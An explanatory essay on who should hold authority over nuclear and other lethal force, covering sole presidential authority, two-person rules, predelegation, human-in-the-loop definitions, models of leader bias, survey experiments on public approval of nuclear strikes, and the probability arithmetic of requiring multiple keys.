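# One decision-maker or several: who should control nuclear and other lethal force

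## What it means to control the decision to use force

The president of the United States can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's agreement, but no officer who would fire the missiles can do so alone. According to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a Federation of American Scientists study of launch authority, each crew for land-based missiles has two officers, who turn their keys at the same moment to cast the crew's single vote. A squadron of fifty missiles has five crews, and two of them must vote to launch before any missile can be fired. On a submarine, four people reportedly have to take part in a launch.

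A similar contrast seems to hold in most other nuclear-armed states. *NC3 Decision Making* (Wellerstein, 2019), a historian's survey of who may order nuclear use, finds that this power generally appears to rest with one head of state, with a few possible exceptions. The gravest decision in the system therefore usually requires the fewest people, because everywhere else in the handling of nuclear weapons the standard is a two-person rule, under which no individual can handle or launch a weapon alone.

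President Truman took control of the decision to use nuclear weapons at the end of the Second World War to limit his generals, as Dumbacher recounts in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* for the Council on Foreign Relations. American officials of the period assumed that soldiers would be more willing than civilians to use the bomb, so giving a single civilian the final say was a safeguard. On that view, sole authority and the two-person rule were both meant to stop the military from using the weapon on its own initiative. Neither protects against a bad order from the president. Civilian control also does not require a single civilian, since, as Wellerstein points out, a state could require two to agree.

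The other standard reasons for a single decision-maker are speed and the credibility of the threat to retaliate. These reasons are easier to judge if we distinguish some ideas that people often confuse in public debate.

### Who orders, who agrees, who advises, who fires

*Use authority* is the recognised power to order the use of a weapon. A person has *sole authority* when the order needs nobody else's agreement. One person gives the order, someone else may have to agree to it, others advise, and others transmit the order and fire the weapon. If someone objects and the order is still valid, that person is an adviser rather than someone who must agree.

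In the American system, the president alone can order a nuclear launch. Many people may advise the president, but nobody else has to agree. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2021 memorandum in which General Mark Milley, then the country's most senior military officer, placed his post in the "chain of communication" for a nuclear launch and outside the "chain of command". Wellerstein concludes that a determined president could also bypass the secretary of defense. He traces the common belief that the secretary must agree to statutes that describe the normal military chain of command.

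The people who carry out the order are harder to classify. Anyone whose action is needed can refuse to act, and defenders of the present arrangement often argue that officers would refuse an insane order. But an officer who refuses is disobeying and risks a court martial and the loss of a career, whereas someone whose consent the rules require may refuse as part of the job. The Congressional Research Service expects that doubts about an order's legality would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to outright refusal. Wellerstein asks those who take comfort in the informal veto why, if it is a good thing, it isn't written down. An unwritten veto may fail when someone needs it, and it also leaves an adversary unsure whether orders will be carried out.

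Authority to use force is separate from the physical ability to use it. A crew may be able to fire without having the right to. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, uses this distinction to classify nuclear states, and examines when each one gives its lower-level commanders the ability to fire: in peacetime, early in a crisis, or late in one. Crews can have the ability without the authority for a long time. Knight-Boyle notes that American submarine crews kept some technical capability to launch after losing contact with their superiors until 1997, when the Pentagon finished fitting coded control devices to submarine missiles.

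### Always and never

*Positive control* means that the forces carry out a proper order, and *negative control* means that they do not act without one. Usage varies somewhat. The US Air Force doctrine document *Annex 3-72 Nuclear Operations* (2015) uses the heading "positive control" for a passage requiring both a quick response and a check that the order is genuine. Still, the two aims are distinct, and a measure that serves one often makes the other harder to achieve.

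A state can exercise negative control by storing warheads apart from their missiles, requiring several people to be present, or building a code-operated lock, known as a permissive action link, into the weapon. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, observes that specialists have always treated these locks as a way to delay unauthorised use, since somebody with the weapon and enough time might get past one.

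The political scientist Peter Feaver named the combined demand the *always/never problem*. *Nuclear Surety*, a US Department of Defense handbook chapter on keeping the weapons safe and under control, requires that a weapon "always detonate on an intended target when authorized by the President" and never otherwise. For the hardware, engineers express "never" as a maximum probability. Before a weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in a credible accident, such as a fire or a plane crash. It is hard to see what a comparable figure for a leader's or a lieutenant's judgement would be based on.

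With people, the two halves of the demand conflict fairly directly. Arceneaux gives two examples. A leader who lets field commanders use nuclear weapons in an emergency speeds up the response to an attack but removes layers of permission, which makes unwanted use more likely. A leader who insists on tight central oversight leaves fewer ways for a weapon to go off without approval, but slows the response, so an enemy might destroy the arsenal before the order arrives. Narang frames the choice around what the force does when it loses contact with the capital. A force that then does nothing *fails safe*, while one whose crews can still fire *fails deadly*. A state that can absorb a first strike and still retaliate can accept a force that fails safe, but a weaker state that expects to lose its communications early in a war may feel it cannot.

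The always/never scheme covers whether an order is authorised but not whether it is wise, which matters a good deal for sole authority. A foolish order from the right person is authorised, so it falls under "always". A launch system could therefore satisfy both halves of the scheme perfectly and still carry out a catastrophic mistake. Wellerstein places a required second consent somewhere between positive and negative control because it changes what counts as a proper order.

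### Both to sign, or either to sign

People who worry about one person's power often call for "distributing" control. The word covers two arrangements with opposite effects.

A couple with a joint bank account can require both signatures for every payment or let either partner sign alone. Two people have a say under both rules, but the risks differ. If both must sign, neither can empty the account in anger and a fraudster has to deceive two people, but the rent goes unpaid when one of them is in hospital. If either can sign, the rent still gets paid, but one reckless partner can empty the account.

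Under a mandate of *joint consent*, an order is valid only if a set number of people agree. Under a mandate of *independent authority*, each of several people or systems may act alone. Joint consent makes wrongful use less likely and a failure to act more likely, while independent authority does the opposite. Readers therefore cannot assess a proposal to involve more people until its author says which mandate the group would have.

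Real systems can require several people to act together and still have backups in case some refuse. In the American missile squadron, both officers in a crew must act together, and a launch takes two crews, which leaves three to spare. One rogue crew cannot launch, but as Knight-Boyle points out, six officers could refuse the order and the missiles would still launch. The designers protected against both a crew that fires without orders and crews that refuse to fire when ordered. How much protection each extra key adds is a matter of probability, and depends heavily on whether the key-holders' errors are independent.

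The clearest American case of independent authority is *predelegation*, permission given in advance for subordinates to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. President Eisenhower began with a narrow version in 1956, for air defence against bombers attacking American territory. Communications were poor and early warning barely existed, and Eisenhower asked advisers to picture a field commander whose radar showed enemy bombers about to attack. Instructions he approved in 1959 went further, allowing certain commanders to answer a major attack with nuclear weapons if there was no time, or no way, to reach the president. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the new national security adviser, warned President Kennedy that a subordinate facing a large Russian military action "could start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Eisenhower had set limits and worried about them, but giving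 more commanders this authority still increased the number of people who could misread a radar screen.

Later administrations withdrew these permissions step by step, and Knight-Boyle dates what appears to be the last formal one to 1992. General Robert Kehler, a former head of the command that runs American nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that the change reflected a gradual recognition that the risks outweighed the benefits. Better communications and warning also made presidents more willing to give up the permissions, because commanders were less likely to lose contact with the president.

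### Why a leader may have only minutes

The time available for a decision limits how many people can take part in it, and that time varies with the kind of use. *First use* means using nuclear weapons before an enemy has used them. *Retaliation* is a response to an enemy's nuclear attack. A state can retaliate after the warheads have landed, which strategists call *riding out the attack*, or it can *launch on warning*, firing in response to sensor reports while the enemy's missiles are still in the air.

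A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, but the Congressional Research Service reports estimates that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and choose a response. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a launch almost at once, but by Knight-Boyle's account the ground radars that could confirm it would pick up an intercontinental missile only after about ten minutes. Officers also have to decide whether the warning is believable, reach the president and explain the options. Once the president has chosen, the command centre needs about a minute to send out the order, and land-based missiles need at least a couple more to fire. A missile from a submarine near the coast might arrive in about 15 minutes.

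The warning system has a check similar to a second signature. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) describes how the system uses two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared, so that a fault in one is unlikely to appear in the other. But the president is not required to wait for the second source, which is advisory in the same sense as the secretary of defense.

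The time pressure comes from wanting to launch before the attack lands. A president willing to absorb the attack first has longer to decide, because submarines at sea would probably survive and bombers can leave their bases early. Critics of launch on warning point to several false alarms during the Cold War, any of which could have set off a global nuclear war if a president had acted on it within the half hour. Defenders reply that the president is free to wait, that nobody would be likely to read ambiguous signals as an all-out attack, and that having the option to launch promptly strengthens deterrence. This reply is reasonable, but it depends on the president being sensible, and under sole authority there is no other check to keep a false alarm from leading to a launch.

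First use is different because no incoming warhead forces a quick decision. The United States has never pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, and the president needs no more agreement to do so than to retaliate. The need for speed is a strong argument for letting one person decide alone in a launch on warning, but a much weaker one for first use. A president might still want surprise or fear losing the opportunity, but those are weaker reasons than a missile already in flight.

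A *decapitation strike* is an attack meant to kill the leaders or cut the communications needed to order retaliation. Concentrating authority invites such an attack. Requiring two people to consent can make the problem worse, because killing either one blocks the order. In response, Wellerstein suggests letting one person decide alone under conditions set in advance, which might remove the incentive for such a strike. Predelegation addresses the same fear but has the drawback Bundy described.

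### The human in the loop

The question of who controls the decision arises again when machines are involved, both in nuclear forces and in much smaller weapons. The usual terms describe where a person stands in relation to the "loop" in which a system finds and attacks a target. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* defines three terms. A human is *in the loop* when the weapon needs a person to select and authorise the specific targets it engages, a definition the Pentagon adopted in 2012. A human is *on the loop* when they can stop the system, but it otherwise chooses and attacks targets without input. When the human is *out of the loop*, the process is fully automatic.

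A human in the loop is like a bank employee who must sign a payment before it goes out, while a human on the loop can only try to cancel a payment that is already going through. Whether they can cancel it in time depends on how fast the machine moves and how closely they are watching. If the supervisor of an on-the-loop weapon is distracted or loses the connection, the weapon attacks by default.

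Requiring a human in the loop also guarantees less than it may seem to, because it doesn't specify how many people must agree or how well they must understand what they are approving. An American president who alone orders a strike because of a computer's false report would meet the requirement. Dumbacher, who worked on the American commitment to human control, thinks the main danger AI poses to nuclear forces is inaccurate information flowing into the command system. A person at the final step may have no way to detect it. Governments have not agreed on definitions or limits for the use of AI tools in nuclear operations.

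From missile silos to armed drones, the question is when adding or removing a decision-maker makes wrongful killing less likely, and what drawbacks the change has. Killing can be wrongful in several ways. Someone may fire without authority, which two-person rules were built to prevent. A leader may act in good faith on a false alarm, and a second person helps there only if that person has another source of information or is readier to doubt. Or a leader may know the facts and order a killing that should not happen, in which case the second person needs the authority to refuse and enough independence to want to. Adding a decision-maker causes delay and may make a threat of retaliation less convincing to an enemy. Wellerstein warns that larger groups can also weaken responsibility, because each member leaves the hard judgement to the rest.

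## Objectivity and self-interest: why one judge is distrusted

A leader who lacks *objectivity* may misjudge the facts or the costs and order a killing that should not happen. They may have bad information, be angry, or fail to grasp the scale of what they are about to do. Another leader may judge the situation correctly but order the attack anyway out of *self-interest*, because it benefits them at the country's expense.

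James Madison, one of the main drafters of the American Constitution, had both failings in mind when he explained why it denies the president the sole power to make peace. He wrote in *Helvidius Nos. 1, 2, and 4* (1793) that this power would require more wisdom than one citizen could be expected to have, and would bring temptations "too strong for the virtue" of any one person.

### Judges in their own case

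The English philosopher John Locke made the argument from self-interest before Madison. In *Second Treatise of Government* (1690), he considered the objection that people without a government would be judges in their own cases if they punished the wrongs done to them. Self-love would make them favour themselves and their friends, and passion and revenge would make them punish others too harshly. Locke agreed, and thought government was the proper remedy, but he added that absolute monarchs "are but men". A king who commands a multitude and whom nobody may question is also a judge in his own case, and his subjects must submit whether he acts from reason, mistake or passion. Locke thought they would be better off with no government, since a person who judges badly there has to answer to everyone else.

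Locke also observed that the rulers of independent states live in this ungoverned condition with one another, because they share no higher authority. A president considering a nuclear strike is therefore a judge in their own case in two disputes, one between the president's country and its enemy, and the other between the president's private interests and those of the citizens. A second official from the same government might be fairly neutral in the dispute with the citizens, but would still be a party to the one with the enemy.

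Madison described what a leader stands to gain from war in his reply to Alexander Hamilton, who had argued that the powers of war and treaty are executive by nature. In war, Madison wrote, the executive directs a new army, spends the public money, hands out offices and honours, and collects the glory. Ambition, avarice, vanity and the love of fame therefore all work against peace. He wanted rules suited to the presidents a country would ordinarily get, because it could not count on the rare person who is not moved by such temptations.

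Immanuel Kant argued in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that citizens will hesitate if their consent is needed for a war, because they will have to fight it, pay for it, repair the damage and carry the debt. He thought a ruler who treats the state as personal property gives up none of his banquets, hunts or palaces, and so may start a war for trivial reasons.

### A model of the biased leader

In *Political Bias and War* (2007), the economists Jackson and Morelli define a leader's *political bias*, B, as the leader's share of the gains from war divided by the leader's share of what the country puts at risk. When B is 1, the leader's incentives match the country's. When B is above 1, the leader has a larger share of the gains than of the risks. The gains can be money, power, personal recognition, a better chance of re-election, or business for friends.

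In a simplified form of the model, *p* is the chance of winning, G is what the winner takes, and C is everything the country expects to lose, including what it would lose in a defeat. The leader goes to war if

B × *p*G > C.

Suppose two equally rich countries each have an even chance of winning a war, so *p* = 0.5. The winner takes 100 from the loser, and the fighting costs each side 30. Each country's expected gain is 0.5 × 100 = 50. Its expected loss is the 30 spent on fighting plus a half chance of losing 100, so C = 80. A leader with a bias of B = 1 compares 50 with 80 and stays at peace. A leader with B = 2 values the same gain at 100 and goes to war, although the country will be 30 worse off on average. Leaders choose war when B is above 1.6. Better intelligence would not change the second leader's decision, because that leader already judges the odds and losses correctly.

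The countries might still strike a bargain. If the other country's leader is unbiased, they expect war to cost 30 and should be willing to pay up to that much to avoid it. The leader with a bias of 2 would settle for 10. But once the bias rises above 4, the aggressor would reject even the most the other side would offer. Jackson and Morelli show that two unbiased leaders can always find a deal that avoids war, provided both sides can commit to it. They suggest this is one reason democracies rarely fight each other, assuming democratic leaders are less biased.

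A country may do well to choose a biased leader. An aggressive leader can extract larger concessions, so long as the bias is not strong enough to cause a war the country doesn't want. In the model, when the two countries can pay each other, at least one of them chooses a biased leader. The trait that makes someone a useful negotiator may therefore make it dangerous to give that person sole authority.

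### Gambling to stay in office

Fear of losing office can make a leader more cautious than the country would like, which in the model means a bias below 1. But it can have the opposite effect once a war is going badly. The political scientists George Downs and David Rocke analysed this in 1994 under the name *gambling for resurrection*. Suppose a leader is sure to lose office if the war ends now, but has a one in ten chance of winning it by escalating. The leader has nothing more to lose by escalating, even if nine times out of ten it only adds to the dead. Voters who punish failed wars therefore discourage leaders from starting reckless ones, but also give a leader who is already losing a reason to continue.

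This argument may apply less to nuclear war, which might kill the leader too. An all-out exchange would offer little to win, and Kant's ruler would suffer with everyone else and lose his palaces. Jackson and Morelli prove that, for any given level of bias, neither country wants war if its costs are high enough compared with the gains. In that case self-interest restrains the leader, and deterrence relies on that restraint.

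That restraint is weaker when the enemy has no nuclear weapons and cannot threaten the leader's life in return, or when a dictator expects defeat to end in prison or execution anyway.

Thinking about their own deaths may make people more vengeful rather than calmer. *Why does Existential Threat Promote Intergroup Violence* reports an experiment, set in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, in which reminders of death strengthened participants' wish to restore justice but did not significantly affect their cost-benefit reasons for violence. This happened only when the attack they were responding to had done relatively severe harm. The evidence is indirect, since none of the participants was deciding whether to start a war, but it gives some reason to doubt that a leader under attack would think mainly about survival. A desire for revenge may also make a threat to retaliate believable, because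 a leader whose country is already in ruins would otherwise have little reason to fire back.

### How ordinary people judge a nuclear strike

The best-known experiments on objectivity use a scenario that the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino devised for *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). Participants read a mock news story about a war that began when Iran attacked the United States in response to sanctions. An American ground invasion has stalled, and continuing it would kill an estimated 20,000 American soldiers. The president could instead drop one nuclear weapon on Mashhad, Iran's second-largest city, to shock the government into surrender. Some participants read that the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians, and others read 2 million. Almost 60% said they would approve of the strike, and those who read the higher figure were no less likely to approve.

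In *Virtuous violence from the war room to death row*, Slovic, Mertz and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment online with 444 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans. This time 34.2% approved. The difference may come largely from the answer scale. Sagan and Valentino had left the middle points unlabelled, while the later survey marked each one as approval or disapproval. Such a large drop is a reason not to put much weight on the overall level of support in either survey. Respondents' indifference to the number of deaths held up better, as 34.5% approved when the bomb would kill 100,000 people and 33.9% when it would kill 2 million.

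The psychologists call this *psychic numbing*, meaning that people's feelings don't keep pace with the size of a loss. This numbing is better evidence of poor judgement than the approval itself. Someone who values one American soldier above many Iranian civilians may hold an ugly view without getting any fact wrong, but it is harder to explain why another 1.9 million deaths should make almost no difference. However, each participant saw only one figure, so nobody knowingly treated the two death tolls as equal. A president given one option with one estimate would be in the same position.

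Approval also varied with attitudes unrelated to military strategy. Slovic and colleagues gave participants one point for each of four views: supporting the death penalty, supporting raids on immigrants, supporting a restrictive abortion law, and putting gun rights ahead of gun control. They treated these views as signs of a wish to punish, but acknowledged that opponents of abortion might object to the label. Fewer than 10% of participants with no points approved of the strike, compared with 66% of those with all four. Supporters of the strike tended to think it was ethical and to blame Iran's leaders for the deaths. The researchers call this *virtuous violence*, other scholars' term for harm that people commit because they believe it is right.

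One weakness of the scenario is its lack of a diplomatic option. In a second survey, of 219 people, the researchers therefore described a conventional missile strike that might kill 150 Iranians, in retaliation for the downing of an aircraft with one American pilot. Participants could reject the strike, and 36.5% favoured it. The same attitudes predicted their answers.

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, varied the number of American soldiers at risk. Its 2,957 participants read versions of the Iran story in which the ground war would kill between 100 and 40,000 American soldiers, or a version with no figure. Support for the bomb that would kill 100,000 people rose from 13.8% with no figure to 50% at 40,000 soldiers. That rise could reflect ordinary weighing of lives lost against lives saved, but more than 20% of participants preferred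 a nuclear strike even when it would save only 100 soldiers, in a war the United States expected to win anyway. Republicans were more willing than Democrats to use the bomb, but most of the gap disappeared among people with similarly punitive attitudes.

The researchers then offered everyone both bombs alongside the ground war. Among people who had at first seen only the 2-million-death option, support for a nuclear strike of either size rose from 27.6% to 40.0%. Slovic and colleagues attribute this to comparison, because a bomb that kills 100,000 looks moderate beside one that kills 2 million. The rise could also have come from people who consistently accept the smaller strike and reject the larger one. Comparing the two groups' final choices is a fairer test, because both groups then had the same three options. Among people who had first seen the smaller bomb, total support was 32.2%, nearly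 eight points lower. People were randomly assigned which bomb they saw first, so the earlier option seems to have influenced the later choice. An official who drafts a president's options could have a similar influence without meaning to.

### From the public to the president

These survey experiments do not directly measure how leaders decide. The participants were anonymous, received a small payment, and had no briefing or responsibility for the result. Sagan and Valentino warned that their experiments could not show how future presidents and their advisers would weigh such a choice. Slovic and colleagues were less reserved in 2020, though they based this part of their case mostly on history rather than the surveys. They pointed out that American leaders killed hundreds of thousands of Japanese people to end one war and then aimed nuclear weapons at hundreds of millions of people in the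 Soviet Union. They also found little evidence that presidents receive training for such decisions.

The surveys do show that these habits of judgement are common in the population from which leaders come, and that people differ widely. Under sole authority, the decision depends on where one person falls between the 10% and the 66%. Institutions may limit the damage more in some countries than in others. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* argues that many newer nuclear powers have regimes built around one leader, who is freer to act on biases such as overconfidence. Another such bias is the *prominence effect*, in which the consideration that seems most important crowds out the rest.

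In May 2026, during the American war with Iran, two of these researchers applied the findings to President Donald Trump. Slovic and McDermott (2026) argued in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* that he showed many of the psychological characteristics that may lead to unwise use of nuclear weapons. They wrote, in a passage reposted by the website Interfluidity, that violence can come to feel righteous when people see it as protecting their own side and ending chaos. On 15 October Trump said he would not use nuclear weapons against Iran, according to Common Dreams' *200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran*.

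Slovic and McDermott were making an argument about risk, not a clinical diagnosis. The surveys support the general link between punitive attitudes and approval of nuclear use, but they cannot predict what one individual will do. In the 2020 survey about the missile strike, 68% of older, white, male, conservative Republicans supported it. Trump fits that description and had ordered a similar strike on Iran in 2019, but he called it off after an adviser persuaded him it was disproportionate.

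### Fisher's proposal

In 1981 Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor who specialised in negotiation, suggested a drastic remedy for psychic numbing. A volunteer would accompany the president with the launch codes in a capsule implanted near the heart, and carry a large knife. To get the codes, the president would have to kill the volunteer by hand. Fisher wanted the president to look at one person and grasp what death is before ordering the deaths of millions. In terms of the political bias model, the president would also personally bear some of the harm.

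Fisher said that friends in the Pentagon were horrified, because having to kill someone might distort the president's judgement and the president might never press the button. The objection has some merit, because if the threat of retaliation prevents wars, making retaliation unbearable could encourage an enemy to attack. Revulsion at stabbing an innocent person would also deter a president from giving a justified order as much as an unjustified one, and it would do least to restrain a president who felt none. Fisher's defenders can answer that a president unable to face one death should not order millions. But the proposal still relies on one person's judgement, since the volunteer has no say in whether the order is right.

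### The case for one decision-maker

Hamilton gave the classic defence of a single executive in *The Federalist*, the essays he wrote with Madison and John Jay to win support for the Constitution. In No. 70 he argued that one person can act with "decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch", while two people with equal power may become rivals and divide the government into factions. In No. 74 he said that directing a war, more than any other task of government, requires one person in charge. Locke distrusted absolute monarchs, but he also left decisions on war and peace to the executive. He thought foreign affairs changed too much to be governed by fixed laws, and he feared disorder if different people commanded the state's forces separately.

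Wellerstein traces the general idea to Plato's argument that a ship can have only one captain, and notes that Plato used it to defend dictatorship. There are many workable ways to run a state, and he doubts that nuclear technology requires one particular form of control. But he thinks speed matters for countries that might lose their weapons in a first strike. He also finds that, at least through the 1960s, American presidents several times restrained military advisers who were more warlike than they were.

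Hamilton's argument is also narrower than it may seem, because he was writing about how to direct a war and accepted that the legislature would decide whether to declare one. He thought slow deliberation and disagreement were often useful in a legislature. This division between directing a war and declaring one is hard to apply to nuclear orders. Retaliating against an attack looks like directing a war that has already begun, but a surprise strike on a country at peace looks much more like starting one.

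His argument about accountability is harder to answer. If several people share a decision, each can blame the others, and the public may not know whom to punish. A single elected president can't shift the blame, and knowing this might well make a person more careful. But elections are a weak safeguard against nuclear war, because voters can punish a president only after people have died. A leader who is already losing a war may also respond to the threat of punishment by taking greater risks.

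Groups can also make poor decisions. The psychologist Irving Janis introduced the theory of *groupthink* in the early 1970s to explain how this happens in close-knit groups, whose members keep their doubts to themselves to preserve unity. One of his main examples was the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, which President Kennedy's advisers went along with despite private misgivings. Adding people to such a group does little to improve its judgement, and their apparent agreement may make the leader overconfident.

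Janis worked from a small number of historical cases whose outcomes he already knew, so his theory is more useful as a warning than as a measure of how often groups fail. Many of the same advisers did better in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and Janis recommended that leaders hold back their own opinions at first and ask someone to argue the other side, not that they decide alone. Group size may also matter. Wellerstein notes that sociologists have studied it since 1908, and repeats a colleague's summary of the early work, that two people can get things done but three or more get in the way. If this is right, it is a stronger argument against a committee than against requiring a second person's approval.

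### What a second person would correct

A second decision-maker helps most with failings particular to one person. In the worked example, a leader with a bias of 2 wants a war, but a second person with a bias of 1 would refuse, even with the same information. Drunkenness, exhaustion, illness and sudden rage are also unlikely to affect both people at once.

How much a second decision-maker helps depends on who that person is. An appointee who would lose their job along with the president has a similar reason to gamble, and two people with equally punitive attitudes may both consider the same strike virtuous. Slovic and colleagues concluded in 2020 that no president should have sole authority, but they also wanted advisers with different political views and values, which requiring a second signature does not guarantee.

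Two people can also believe the same false alarm, or be swayed by the same misleading comparison if they receive the same list of options. After thousands of their fellow citizens have died, both may hate the enemy and want revenge. A colleague from the same country is no more neutral in that dispute than the president is. A foreign ally might be more detached, and a machine has no office to lose, though it may not judge more objectively.

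The second person's self-interest can do harm too. They might refuse to approve a justified order because they fear for their reputation, or because an enemy has bribed or threatened them. Under joint consent, that refusal could stop a country from responding to an attack.

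## Missile launch crews and the arithmetic of requiring more than one key

Crews of the Minuteman, the American land-based nuclear missile, can launch only by joint consent. Their procedures show how much equipment it takes to stop one person from firing alone, and simple probability is enough to work out the drawback of that protection.

### From the order to the launch

Two officers in an underground control centre are normally responsible for ten missiles. If the president orders a strike, they receive a coded message of about 150 characters. According to Knight-Boyle, it contains the strike plan, the launch time, codes that show the order is genuine, and codes that unlock the missiles. The officers take a sealed card from a safe and check its codes against those in the message. The safe has two locks, and each officer can open only one.

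The officers then enter the number of the strike plan, which gives the missiles their targets (in peacetime they are aimed at the open ocean), and unlock the missiles. In *The myth of the big red button*, Wiese quotes an Air Force code controller who compares this step to cocking a pistol. To launch, the officers must turn a key and three other switches at the same moment. The National Park Service explains that the launch switches at Delta One, a Cold War control centre, were 12 feet apart so that one person could not turn both keys at once.

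Each launch crew casts only one vote, which goes to missiles across the squadron, according to Twentieth Air Force's *Mighty Ninety demonstrates weapon system reliability*. The second vote can come from another crew or from an airborne command post. Wiese adds that the airborne command post could still launch the missiles even if an enemy had compromised every crew on the ground.

The Air Force also screens its officers through a reliability programme, which removes people who seem more likely than others to launch without an order or less likely to turn their keys when ordered.

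### Locks that commanders did not want

The unlock codes were added later. They resemble permissive action links, locks that the United States first needed for its bombs in Europe. Some of those bombs were on allied aircraft with allied pilots, and the only sign of American control that inspectors found was an American sentry with a rifle. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons sent to NATO commands, for both American and allied forces.

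The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) includes advice from Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, on what a lock on a nuclear weapon might achieve. The easiest aim was to stop a single deranged person from using the weapon. It was harder to stop American or allied troops from using it without permission in a crisis or battle, and hardest to make it useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it. Wiesner thought the available locks would probably stop the deranged person and would deter the troops. Making a seized weapon useless would require a lock that destroyed the weapon when someone tampered with it.

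Military leaders resisted the locks because they feared losing their independence and because a faulty lock could make a weapon useless in wartime. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could improve both safety and readiness, and they considered readiness more important. Wiesner thought the lock was too simple to make the weapons less reliable, but acknowledged that the weapons would not work if the code never arrived from headquarters. Commanders could restore readiness by releasing the code to the American officer guarding the weapon, but that would remove most of the lock's protection. The military eventually accepted the locks, partly because they let it spread weapons over more sites without losing control of them.

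Blair (2014), a Princeton researcher who had served on a missile crew, agreed with the historian Eric Schlosser that the desire for readily usable weapons had overridden concerns about safety. For example, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on locks for Minuteman missiles until a feasibility report was ready. The control centres later had a panel for an unlocking code, but Blair (2015) reports that until 1977 the code was 00000000 and all the crews knew it.

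Blair has better evidence than the Air Force, which told Congress that a code of eight zeroes had never been used to enable or launch a Minuteman. A 1973 manual required crews to keep the panel set to eight zeroes under normal conditions, and the launch checklist had no step for entering anything else. The official history of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, also describes a programme in 1977 to remove the code from the control centres and so end their "independent launch capability". The computer scientist Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, rightly objected that an earlier note by Blair had confused permissive action links with "use control systems", which block the launch rather than the warhead. But whichever name is used, until 1977 the keys and the second vote were the only technical barriers to crews willing to break the rules.

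### What a second key does to the odds

Let *a* be the chance that one person approves an order they should reject, such as a forgery. Let *b* be the chance that the same person fails to approve a valid order, perhaps because they are ill or doubt it is genuine. Suppose *a* is 1% and *b* is 2%. These numbers and all the results below are only illustrations. US Strategic Command defines a probability that crews will receive a valid order and carry it out, but according to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, it leaves that probability out of its calculations of weapon reliability, so the overall chance of success is unknown.

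If two people must both approve, and their mistakes are independent, a wrongful approval requires both to make a mistake:

*a* × *a* = *a*² = 0.01%.

A valid order goes through only if neither person fails, which has a probability of (1 − *b*)². The chance that the order fails is therefore

1 − (1 − *b*)² = 2*b* − *b*² = 3.96%.

The second key makes wrongful approval a hundred times less likely, a drop of 0.99 percentage points, but it makes failure to launch on a valid order almost twice as likely, a rise of 1.96 points. If forged and valid orders were equally common, the second key would be worth having as long as a wrongful launch did more than about twice as much harm as a failure to launch. A government that expects its enemies to strike as soon as they doubt its ability to retaliate might not accept the added risk of failure even then.

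A third person can improve both figures. Suppose any two of three people can approve an order. Three different pairs could make the same mistake, which gives 3*a*², but this counts the case where all three are wrong three times instead of once. The correct figure is

3*a*² − 2*a*³ ≈ 0.03%.

The same formula with *b* in place of *a* gives a chance of about 0.12% that at least two of the three fail to approve a valid order. Requiring two of three people to approve therefore makes both kinds of error less likely than relying on one person.

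A Minuteman squadron has five crews, and a launch needs votes from two of them. Each crew needs both its officers to cast a vote, so on these numbers a crew wrongly votes to launch 0.01% of the time and fails to cast a proper vote 3.96% of the time. For the squadron, the chance of a wrongful launch is about one in ten million, and the chance that a valid order fails is about one in 84,000. Removing the three spare crews would make a wrongful launch ten times less likely, because there would be one possible pair of rogue crews instead of ten, but a valid order would then fail almost 8% of the time.

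### When two people make the same mistake

These results hold only if the officers' mistakes are independent. Suppose instead that half of each officer's errors have a shared cause, such as a forgery good enough to fool anyone. Both officers then wrongly approve 0.5% of the time because of the shared cause. Their separate mistakes coincide only 0.0025% of the time, so the total is still about 0.5%. The second key therefore halves the chance of wrongful approval instead of reducing it a hundredfold.

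| Rule | Wrongful approval, independent errors | Failure, independent errors | Wrongful approval, half of errors shared | Failure, half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 1% | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| Both of two | 0.01% | 3.96% | 0.5% | 3.0% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.12% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

Requiring ten keys would not help much either, since shared errors alone would still cause wrongful approval 0.5% of the time. To do better, a designer has to make the people less alike or give them separate sources of information. Shared errors do slightly reduce the drawback of a second key, because two people who hesitate over the same valid orders block fewer of them than two who hesitate over different ones.

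Missile crews have the same training and receive the same message, and a U.S. Department of Defense article describes all five two-person teams attending one briefing before a shift. Two copies of the same AI model would have even more in common.

An outsider can also deliberately make both key holders fail together. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history of the practice for Sandia National Laboratories, begins with two robberies. In 1983 an employee of the security firm Brink's-Mat told robbers which two guards held the keys and combinations to a vault near Heathrow Airport. The robbers poured flammable liquid over both guards and left with three tons of gold. In Belfast in 2004, criminals took hostages from the families of two bank officials who had keys to the vault, and the officials helped them steal £26.5 million. The security of each vault relied on the difficulty of corrupting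 two people, but the criminals could frighten both with the same threat.

### When any one person can act

Independent authority reverses the arithmetic. If any of ten people may order an attack, all ten must resist a mistake to prevent a wrongful one. The chance that at least one of them gets it wrong is

1 − (1 − *a*)¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%,

even though each is wrong only 1% of the time. In exchange, a valid order is almost certain to be given, since all ten people would have to fail at once. Requiring all ten to agree would have the opposite effect. Wrongful approval would practically disappear if the errors were independent, but a valid order would fail about 18% of the time.

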